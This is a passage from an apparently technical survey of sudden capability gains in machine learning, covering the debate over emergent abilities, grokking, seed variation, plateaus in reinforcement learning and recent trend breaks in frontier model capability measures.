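| 50% | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 60% | 6 | 4 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

Most of the rise in probability happens in the middle fifth of the change. If the network always gives its most likely answer, and all unseen examples behave like this one, accuracy jumps from 0 to 100 percent at the halfway point. The loss falls steadily through the whole first half, so the change is visible in the loss much earlier than in accuracy.

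Scoring cannot explain all of the abruptness in real grokking, though. In the network Nanda and colleagues studied, the loss on unseen examples also stayed high until cleanup, and the weights shrank faster once cleanup began, so part of the breakout was a real acceleration in training. The restricted loss showed the change earlier because it left out the memorised part of the output.

The contrast between a gradual mechanism and an abrupt score is less clear for induction heads. The usual progress measure is how much more a head attends to the correct earlier token than to a wrong one, and it rises at about the same time as the score. This may be because the mechanism needs two heads that depend on each other. A previous-token head does little for copying until an induction head uses its output, and the induction head cannot work without that output. This resembles the two-weight network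 near a saddle point, where each weight grows slowly while the other is small. An induction head itself seems to form quickly, whereas the algorithm for modular addition was forming for thousands of epochs before the test score improved.

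## Emergent abilities across model sizes and the objection from measurement

Induction heads form during a single training run, but the best-known claims of sudden progress in language models compare finished models of different sizes, with each model as one point on a graph. The graph shows a plateau and a breakout if the small models do no better than chance on a task and the large ones do well.

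### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples from earlier experiments and usually measured scale by training compute, counted in arithmetic operations.

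One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA did not score above chance until about 10²³ operations and 68 billion weights. The threshold therefore depended on the model family as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues expected that better training data could lower it.

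Another example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects with four options per question. Models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

Experts can also misjudge why a model of a given size fails at a task. GPT-3 could not beat chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion weights and no major change in architecture.

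The graphs have few points, which limits how well they show whether an ability appeared suddenly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports a significant jump in arithmetic ability between the versions with 13 billion and 175 billion weights. There was no version in between, so the ability could have risen suddenly or gradually over that thirteenfold range.

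### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has L tokens and that a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer earns credit, the expected score is

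pᴸ

For a ten-token answer, raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts the score from 0.11 to 0.60. Four models whose accuracy per token rises in equal steps would compare as follows:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of errors falls steadily, but most of the gain in perfect answers comes in the last step. A short test makes the weaker models look even worse. On 100 questions, the weakest model has about a 90 percent chance of getting none right, even though its true score is above zero.

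Multiple-choice tests usually give full credit if a model ranks the correct option first, and none otherwise. Their scores can therefore hide a steady rise in the probability of the correct answer, as accuracy can during grokking.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only perfect answers counted, performance rose sharply with model size. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, remove or change to correct an answer. On this measure, performance rose smoothly with model size. With many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance when only perfect answers counted.

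"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that was the source of many claimed emergent abilities. More than 92 percent of the claimed abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules: full credit for an exact match, or full credit for ranking the correct option first. Abilities appeared to emerge under at most 5 of the collection's 39 scoring rules. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

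Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose. They trained networks to classify handwritten characters, and accuracy on single images rose smoothly with network size. When they gave credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly, the larger networks appeared to gain the ability suddenly.

This is strong evidence that a scoring rule can create a jump. But Schaeffer and colleagues rescored only some of the tasks, so the 92 percent figure doesn't mean that 92 percent of the abilities vanish under a smoother score. They also say that language models may have real emergent abilities.

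Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of the point. On six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved across small models whose scores were still near chance. But they objected that strict scoring of long answers could not explain jumps on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. The later argument about multiple-choice scoring is a reply to that objection.

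### Tasks that require every step to be right

Sometimes the strict score is the one that matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. Wei and colleagues consider an exact match the only sensible measure for unscrambling the letters of a word. Partial credit can also be misleading. If the correct sum is 5,000, the answers 5,001 and 9,000 both have one wrong digit, but the first is much closer.

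The effect is stronger for longer tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that is 99 percent reliable per step succeeds 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. For the user, this is a real and large gain in capability, even though reliability per step rose by less than one percentage point.

However, someone who had measured the error rate per step and knew the length of the task could have predicted the gain. This prediction is less reliable if the system can notice and repair its own mistakes, because a single error then no longer ruins the task.

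An average score can also hide progress when different questions follow different trends. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions first fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and then improved steadily. At first the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. The score rose sharply when performance on the easy questions began to improve again.

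### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Some abilities appear to have a threshold even when measured with smooth scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, on up to 3 trillion tokens. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested the models on 12 sets of questions.

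Performance improved smoothly from the start on eight of the twelve test sets. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss.

This suggests that size matters mainly because it lowers the loss, which longer training or better data can also do. Du and colleagues note that Meta's 13-billion-weight LLaMA outperformed the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. They therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss.

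They also checked whether the threshold came from the scoring rule. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability that the models gave to the correct option stayed at chance level until about the same loss. The Brier score did improve earlier, but it can do so without any gain in knowledge. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25 percent gets

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

where lower is better. A model that picks an option at random, gives it 70 percent and gives the others 10 percent each averages 1.02. It could improve to 0.75 simply by becoming less confident. Before the threshold, the models in the experiment did no better than 0.75.

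Du and colleagues suspect that the four late sets are harder. The models may also not yet have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, but that can't fully explain the delay, because performance on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the beginning.

The result is a good reason to doubt that scoring explains every plateau, but it is weaker evidence for sudden jumps. After the threshold, performance climbed gradually as the loss fell, so the curve bends at the threshold but does not jump. The researchers tested smooth scores only on the two exams, not on the mathematical problems. The value of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so it does not carry over to frontier models.

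### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

As in linear networks with many modes, a smooth loss curve does not rule out sudden learning of individual skills. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. In this model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and learns the most frequently useful skills first.

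Number the skills from most to least common, and suppose that skill k is needed for a share pₖ of all predictions, where

pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / Z

Here α is a positive constant and Z makes the shares add up to one. Suppose also that each prediction depends on one skill, with an average loss of b before the network learns it and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of

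Lₙ = a + (b − a) Σₖ₍ₖ₎﹥ₙ pₖ ≈ a + (b − a) n^(−α) / (αZ)

The sum runs over the skills the network has not learned, which are those after the nth, and the last step replaces the sum with an integral. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the number of weights N. The loss above its floor a then falls as N^(−α), the smooth power law that researchers observe.

Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 for six models in the Pythia family. At that value, the thousandth most common skill would matter for only about one token in 22,000. Learning it could lower the loss on those tokens by a full unit but the average loss by less than 0.0001. A rare skill, including a dangerous one, could therefore appear suddenly without visibly changing the pretraining loss.

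One test case used 500 versions of the sparse parity problem, some much more common in the training data than others. The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from real language models is more mixed. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, as it should if a single skill is responsible. For most tokens, it dropped at several sizes. That could mean that most predictions draw on several skills, or that learning is not discrete at all. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

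They also tried to identify skills in a small Pythia model by grouping tokens that affected its weights in similar ways. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so this result is compatible with the theory but doesn't strongly support it. A smooth power law is not distinctive evidence for the theory either, because *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives power-law waiting times from a different assumption about how the barriers to better solutions are distributed.

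*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on this model to describe training with a limited supply of text, assuming that repeated passes over the same text do not create new rare skills. If the model is right, forecasters could estimate when a skill will appear from how often it helps predict the training text. However, the model treats skills as independent, and in practice some probably depend on others.

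### Variation between training runs

Most graphs of performance against model size show one training run per size. But two models of the same size can be trained with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the training examples. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that the seed can determine whether a model learns a task.

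In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the average score and the share of successful runs rose much more gradually. On a similar counting task with 250 seeds, they could pick one seed that gave a sudden jump across sizes and another that gave a nearly straight line.

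For example, suppose successful runs score 90 percent and failed runs score zero, and the chance of success is 30 percent for a small model and 70 percent for a larger one. The average score rises from 27 to 63 percent, but no single model scores close to either average. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 49 percent chance of seeing the score rise from zero to 90 percent, and a 9 percent chance of seeing it fall from 90 percent to zero.

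Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously, so the split was not an artefact of strict scoring. They did find one abrupt change in the odds of success. Successful runs first appeared when the models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded.

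Repeating the full training of a large model many times would be too expensive, so the researchers approximated it. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models with random weights, then continued training with 80 different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the training data, runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25 percent, the level of guessing. The model with 1.5 billion weights consistently reached about the level of guessing or better.

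The split in the smaller model was therefore mostly about the format of the answers rather than knowledge of the subjects. It also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions but not in the training loss, so a developer who watched only the training loss could not have told the two groups apart.

### Sparse attention patterns

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced differences in ability between model sizes to the learning of sparse attention patterns. They studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a sequence from earlier in the input. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but every model with 160 or 410 million weights did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from seed to seed.

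Within a run of 143,000 training steps, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart. Probability is a smooth score, so a strict scoring rule cannot explain the rise. As the probability rose, several attention heads became sparse, meaning that they concentrated their attention on a few relevant tokens instead of spreading it widely.

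To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, the researchers copied them from the first checkpoint that could do the task into the one just before it. Changing up to 16 heads in this way recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the network was therefore nearly ready, and the attention patterns were the main missing part. They found similar results on three more tasks, including working out from a sentence which of two people received something.

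They then used artificial tasks to study what makes a pattern hard to find. In one, a transformer had to predict how a row of cells would change. Each cell's next value depended only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The rule was equally simple for rows of any length, but longer rows produced longer plateaus. With 512 cells, the transformer made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they directed its attention to the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row.

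This is some of the best evidence that small language models gain certain skills abruptly, because it combines a smooth score, repeated runs and a direct intervention. It does not provide much warning, though, because the researchers chose which heads to change by looking at a later checkpoint that already had the skill. They also caution that the skills were elementary and that all the language models had fewer than a billion weights.

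### The dispute in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how much emergence there is. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues wrote that sudden breakthroughs fuel "one of the most heated debates in modern AI". But the disagreement is narrower than it was in 2023. Few would now treat a jump on a strict score as sufficient evidence of emergence by itself, and experiments on small models don't fit the claim that smooth scores always remove jumps.

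The two sides have also often studied different things. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers from a few fully trained models, while Baherwani and colleagues followed individual models through training. A skill can form abruptly in every training run and still improve smoothly with model size on average, if larger models are more likely to learn it or learn it sooner.

The main open question is whether complex abilities, such as carrying out a long software project, develop the way sequence copying does. They probably draw on many skills, which would tend to make their progress smoother unless one missing skill delays all the others. It is also unknown how much frontier models would vary between seeds. In the Pythia experiments, the variation in success disappeared at 160 million weights for an easy task, but on harder tasks, much larger models could still succeed with some seeds and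 fail with others. Measuring this at frontier scale would require many training runs, and even one is very expensive.

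## Reinforcement learning runs that stall and then take off

Reinforcement learning can stall for a simpler reason than the other kinds of training covered so far. A model that never solves a problem has no successful attempt to learn from.

### No success, no signal

When a program checks the answers, the model usually attempts each problem several times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In GRPO, a widely used method, attempts with a positive weight become more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. The weight of attempt i is

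Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the average reward for that problem and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of about +3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and every weight is zero (in practice, a tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero). As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, the hardest problems therefore contribute nothing to the update.

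*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far beyond the model, so more steps would not have helped.

Even a low success rate makes a big difference. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in M attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ. For 64 attempts:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success |
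|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% |

On a test that allows one attempt per problem, success rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 both look like failure. In training, where the model makes many attempts at each problem, the lower rate gives a signal on about one problem in 160 and the higher rate on almost half.

Progress also speeds itself up. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, show that some common methods in effect weight a problem by p(1 − p), which is tiny when success is rare. In a toy model where a single number z sets the success rate, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), this gives

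dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

If such a model started with a success rate of 1 in 10,000, its rate would stay below 1 percent for about 99 percent of the time it needs to reach 50 percent. The wait for a first success resembles the memoryless search on a neutral network, but the progress after it is more like a slow escape from a saddle point.

An algorithm can also learn from failures alone by making wrong answers less likely. Heckel and colleagues tried this on number puzzles with a model that began with a success rate of 2.5 percent. It ended at about 80 percent, compared with 74 percent for standard methods. The curves were similar for the first 150 to 200 steps, so the method mostly helped with problems that were still unsolved late in training.

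### Easier problems as a way in

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several ways to train a model that never earns a reward. They gave a model with 1.5 billion weights a map with ten branches, each ten nodes long, and asked for the path from the centre to the end of one branch. The model never found it. Two methods that reward useful intermediate steps and one that encourages varied attempts also failed. All three worked on a small map that the model could already solve about 20 percent of the time.

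Mixing in an equal number of maps with five branches of five nodes solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. But not every easy map helped. When the easy maps had only two branches, the model often explored just two branches of the large maps before answering. When the paths were only two nodes long, the model learned to look up the answer but never to backtrack.

### A breakout after 450 steps

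In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced a clear plateau and breakout in a language model. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write sorting programs in a language the researchers had invented, so it could not have seen solutions in pretraining. In the main set of problems, a program had to accept every tape that contained a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion weights, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each.

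Training made no progress when the researchers rewarded only fully correct programs. They then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. This score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 0.01 percent of programs fully correct. At that point they switched back to the strict reward. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent. At the reported speed of about three days per 1,000 steps, this plateau lasted about 32 hours.

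The model was probably writing an occasional correct program during that time. Each step included 768 attempts, so a success rate of 0.01 percent would produce one correct program about every 13 steps, and a rate of 0.5 percent would produce about four per step. Both rates look like zero on a graph that runs from 0 to 100 percent. Plotting the number of correct programs on a logarithmic scale could show the breakout approaching much earlier.

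Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but in grokking as first described, the network had already fitted its training examples before the delay, whereas this model was still failing on its training problems.

The researchers found similar breakouts with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model and on other problems. In one set of problems, Qwen had to write programs that predict where a ball will be after bouncing inside a container. The model could already solve a few of these, so they used the strict reward from the start. After a long plateau, the success rate jumped to about 70 percent around step 200.

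The new skill transferred only partly. The model solved 70 to 85 percent of new problems that were as easy as those in training, but less than 10 percent of the hard versions. It solved 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined two features it had practised separately, such as a moving container and gravity, compared with almost none before training. It still solved almost none of the special cases in which the ball repeats its path exactly, which require a different kind of solution.

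Some changes made the breakout happen sooner but had drawbacks. Reusing earlier correct programs slowed the climb that followed, and showing the model its failed test cases made training less stable. Practice on another set of puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles were related to the main set. Pattern-matching puzzles led to near-complete mastery of the main set, but equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

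### Gaps between difficulty levels

Whether a run climbs steadily or stalls can also depend on how far apart its easy and hard problems are. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, proved this for a simplified transformer. Each problem gives a starting state and L instructions to apply in order, and the model earns a reward only if the final state is right. It can already carry out a single instruction but has to learn which one to attend to at each step. If Δ is roughly its reliability per step, it solves about Δᴸ of the problems, and the learning signal is proportional to

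Δᴸ(1 − Δ)

A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would solve 59 percent of 5-step problems but only 0.9 percent of 45-step problems. The factor Δᴸ therefore weakens the signal from long problems, while 1 − Δ weakens it from problems the model has nearly mastered.

Longer problems also spread attention more thinly. If the right instruction gets 20 times as much weight as each of the others, it receives 83 percent of the attention in a list of 5 instructions but only 37 percent in a list of 35.

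Suppose the lengths in the training mix grow by a ratio R, such as 5, 15 and 45 for R = 3. The model learns the shortest problems first, and its sharper attention also helps with longer ones. If R is small, the model starts to succeed at the next length while it is still learning from mistakes on the current one. If R is large, it must become almost perfect on the current length first. By then it makes so few mistakes that its attention sharpens very slowly, and the score on the next length stays flat for a long time. The progress during this plateau is hidden, since attention keeps improving while the score stays flat.

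The theorem compares the waits between 99 percent success at one length and 1 percent at the next. Let d be the number of possible states and C a constant that also sets the shortest length in the mix. Leaving out logarithms and factors common to both cases, the wait grows as

- at most d^((1 − C/(C + R))C − 1) when R is a fixed number of at least 2
- d^(C − 1) when R itself grows with d

With C = 6, for example, the wait grows no faster than d for R = 3 and d² for R = 6, but as d⁵ when the ratio keeps growing. These growth rates apply to very large d and don't predict the wait in a particular run. The size of the gap affects how long the plateau lasts more than how fast the breakout is, because once the success rate on the next length reaches 1 percent, the same limit on the time to reach 99 percent applies in both cases.

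The proof relies on strong assumptions. The transformer has one layer, its nearly perfect knowledge of single instructions is frozen, and wrong sequences of instructions almost never lead to the right final state. Training follows the exact average slope, whereas real training estimates it from a limited number of attempts, which may include no successes. Difficulty also depends only on length, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that harder problems in practice may require rare skills, planning or search, which the theory does not cover.

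They tested the idea on real language models by training them to multiply whole numbers, rewarding only exact answers. When all the problems had the same number of digits, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights exceeded 90 percent accuracy on three- or four-digit numbers within 100 steps. On five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps.

They then trained models on mixtures:

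| Model | Small gaps | Large gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 digits | 3, 6 and 9 digits |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 4, 6 and 10 digits | 4, 10 and 18 digits |

With small gaps, performance on each length took off soon after the one before it, and the models made some progress even on the longest numbers. With large gaps, performance on the middle length plateaued for a long time, and performance on the longest stayed at zero. The comparison is fairer for the smaller model, because both of its mixtures end at nine digits. For the larger model, the large-gap mixture also contained much harder problems. The experiments support the prediction of long plateaus, but the models did not break out on the longest numbers within the run.

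The mix of training problems can therefore determine whether the same model improves smoothly or abruptly. A developer could add intermediate problems to make progress steadier and easier to follow, but those problems would have to exercise the right skill, as the maps and puzzles showed. A broad mixture can also hide abrupt learning because, as Sun and colleagues warn, averages over many tasks obscure the few hard problems on which breakouts occur.

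### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or mainly makes rare successes reliable, which they call sharpening. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

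For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems 1 percent of the time. If training makes it always solve one and never the other, its single-attempt score rises from 1 to 50 percent, but its pass@256 falls from 92 to 50 percent.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and for 24 of the problems they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. They also found that training on a stronger model's solutions did raise pass@k. Cai and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with a few worked solutions from a teacher and raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

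The sorting puzzles are the strongest evidence here for new abilities, because the model went from no successes in 128 attempts per problem to solving nearly everything, without a teacher. However, a model with a true success rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a 28 percent chance of failing all 12,800 attempts (128 on each of 100 test problems). Ordinary training failed, which suggests that the rate was lower still, but no finite number of attempts can show that it was zero. Partial credit also gave the model information that a right-or-wrong reward would not have.

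Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves individual steps and thereby builds chains of reasoning that the original model lacked. As with the ten-token answers earlier, more reliable steps can turn near-certain failure into frequent success, which could be described as either sharper steps or a new ability.

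The outcome also seems to depend on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on artificial problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning did not raise pass@128 on problems in that range. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, did raise it on longer problems, including some with 15 to 20 operations. Skills transferred to a new setting, such as from zoos to schools, only if pretraining included some basic examples of that setting. These examples were enough at 1 percent of the data but not at 0.1 percent.

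This reconciles many of the results, but researchers still disagree about what the training changes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-weight model whose score on competition mathematics rose from 10.0 to 19.3 percent after training. They had the original model write the solutions but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4 percent of positions. This recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the original model favour its own likely answers more strongly recovered none. The original model could therefore write most of a good solution but often made the wrong choice at a few important points.

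### Testing a model before reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities a model already has, testers can look for rare successes before training. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, they need about 3/p attempts, where p is the success rate. That is 300 attempts for a rate of 1 in 100 and 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. This is practical if a program can check the answers, but much less so if each attempt needs an expert or a laboratory. The prompt also affects the results. In the study by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, making the original model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35 percent of the gain from training.

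If the training can create abilities, finding no successes is much less reassuring. Testers would also need to measure the component skills, give partial credit, and try short training runs with easier related problems. Even then, the results could be ambiguous. On a harder set of Manufactoria puzzles, the partial-credit score also rose at first, but the model never wrote a fully correct program.

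## Trend breaks in frontier models, 2024 to 2026

Developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale in 2024, and broad measures of AI capability began rising faster at about the same time. In early 2026 the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models also began falling much faster, but the capability measures did not speed up again.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test is useful only over a limited range, since weak models score close to zero on it and strong ones close to 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score for each model. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it relies on item response theory, which can place models and tests on a common scale even if nobody has run every model on every test. In a standard version of this method, a model of capability C has an expected score of

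1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a test of difficulty D, where a sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the test's difficulty. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

The best score on Epoch AI's index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 and estimates the acceleration at 90 percent. Growth continued into 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March, seven months after GPT-5's release. Individual scores can be off by two or three points, so a small gap doesn't reliably show which of two models is better, but errors of that size are very unlikely to explain a near doubling of the growth rate over several years.

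Time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks that models can complete, also began to grow faster. Epoch AI found a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later estimated a larger one. *METR Time Horizons* gives the original trend as a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year, and the newer estimate for recent models as a doubling about every 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

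The faster rate lasted, so this is a trend break. The cause is less clear. Epoch AI notes that within a few months developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning, trained models to reason before answering, and spent more compute on each answer. One of Epoch's four measures, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Developers do train models on tasks like those in many popular tests, so the index and the time horizons could both overstate any general speed-up.

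### One speed-up at each developer

The trend in the industry's best scores can hide differences between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the 2024 break was specific to OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast and dominated the frontier for a while, so the industry's trend became almost the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change in this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Its models then took the lead.

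The date matters because people have explained the two breaks differently. Most attribute OpenAI's to reasoning models, and many attribute Anthropic's to AI systems that help with research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR examined internal data at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. This estimate led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward.

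nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic simply scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. If AI assistance had added a second doubling on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original rate, and it isn't.

A late start on reinforcement learning would double Anthropic's rate only once, whereas help from AI should keep raising the rate as the AI improves and eventually produce a second break at OpenAI too. METR finds no break in the capability indices in early 2026, which fits the late start somewhat better. But AI assistance could have arrived later at OpenAI, or it could have offset a slowdown.

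There is better evidence that AI helps researchers inside Anthropic, though it concerns their output more than the speed of progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, so doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate at which models improve.

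It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's gain was a trend break and how much was a single jump. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its best models had been improving by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, a larger model, scored about 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, scored only about one point above the old trend. From these two models alone, one would conclude that Mythos was a jump and that the rate of progress had not changed.

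The unreleased models count against that conclusion. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could still support a single step at Mythos, but that the internal models continue to rise too steeply. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. The graph has few independent points. dprkay takes two of the internal models to be checkpoints of models that Anthropic also released, since their dates match those of the released models and their scores differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points.

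Outsiders cannot settle the matter with the published evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. The safest reading seems to be a jump combined with a moderately faster trend, but how much each contributed is very uncertain.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. The record is unusually valuable because it covers the base models, before reinforcement learning.

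As Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe it, OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had held out of training. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.91), or 40 percent, for the correct token. (This is a geometric mean, so a few very unlikely tokens lower it a lot.)

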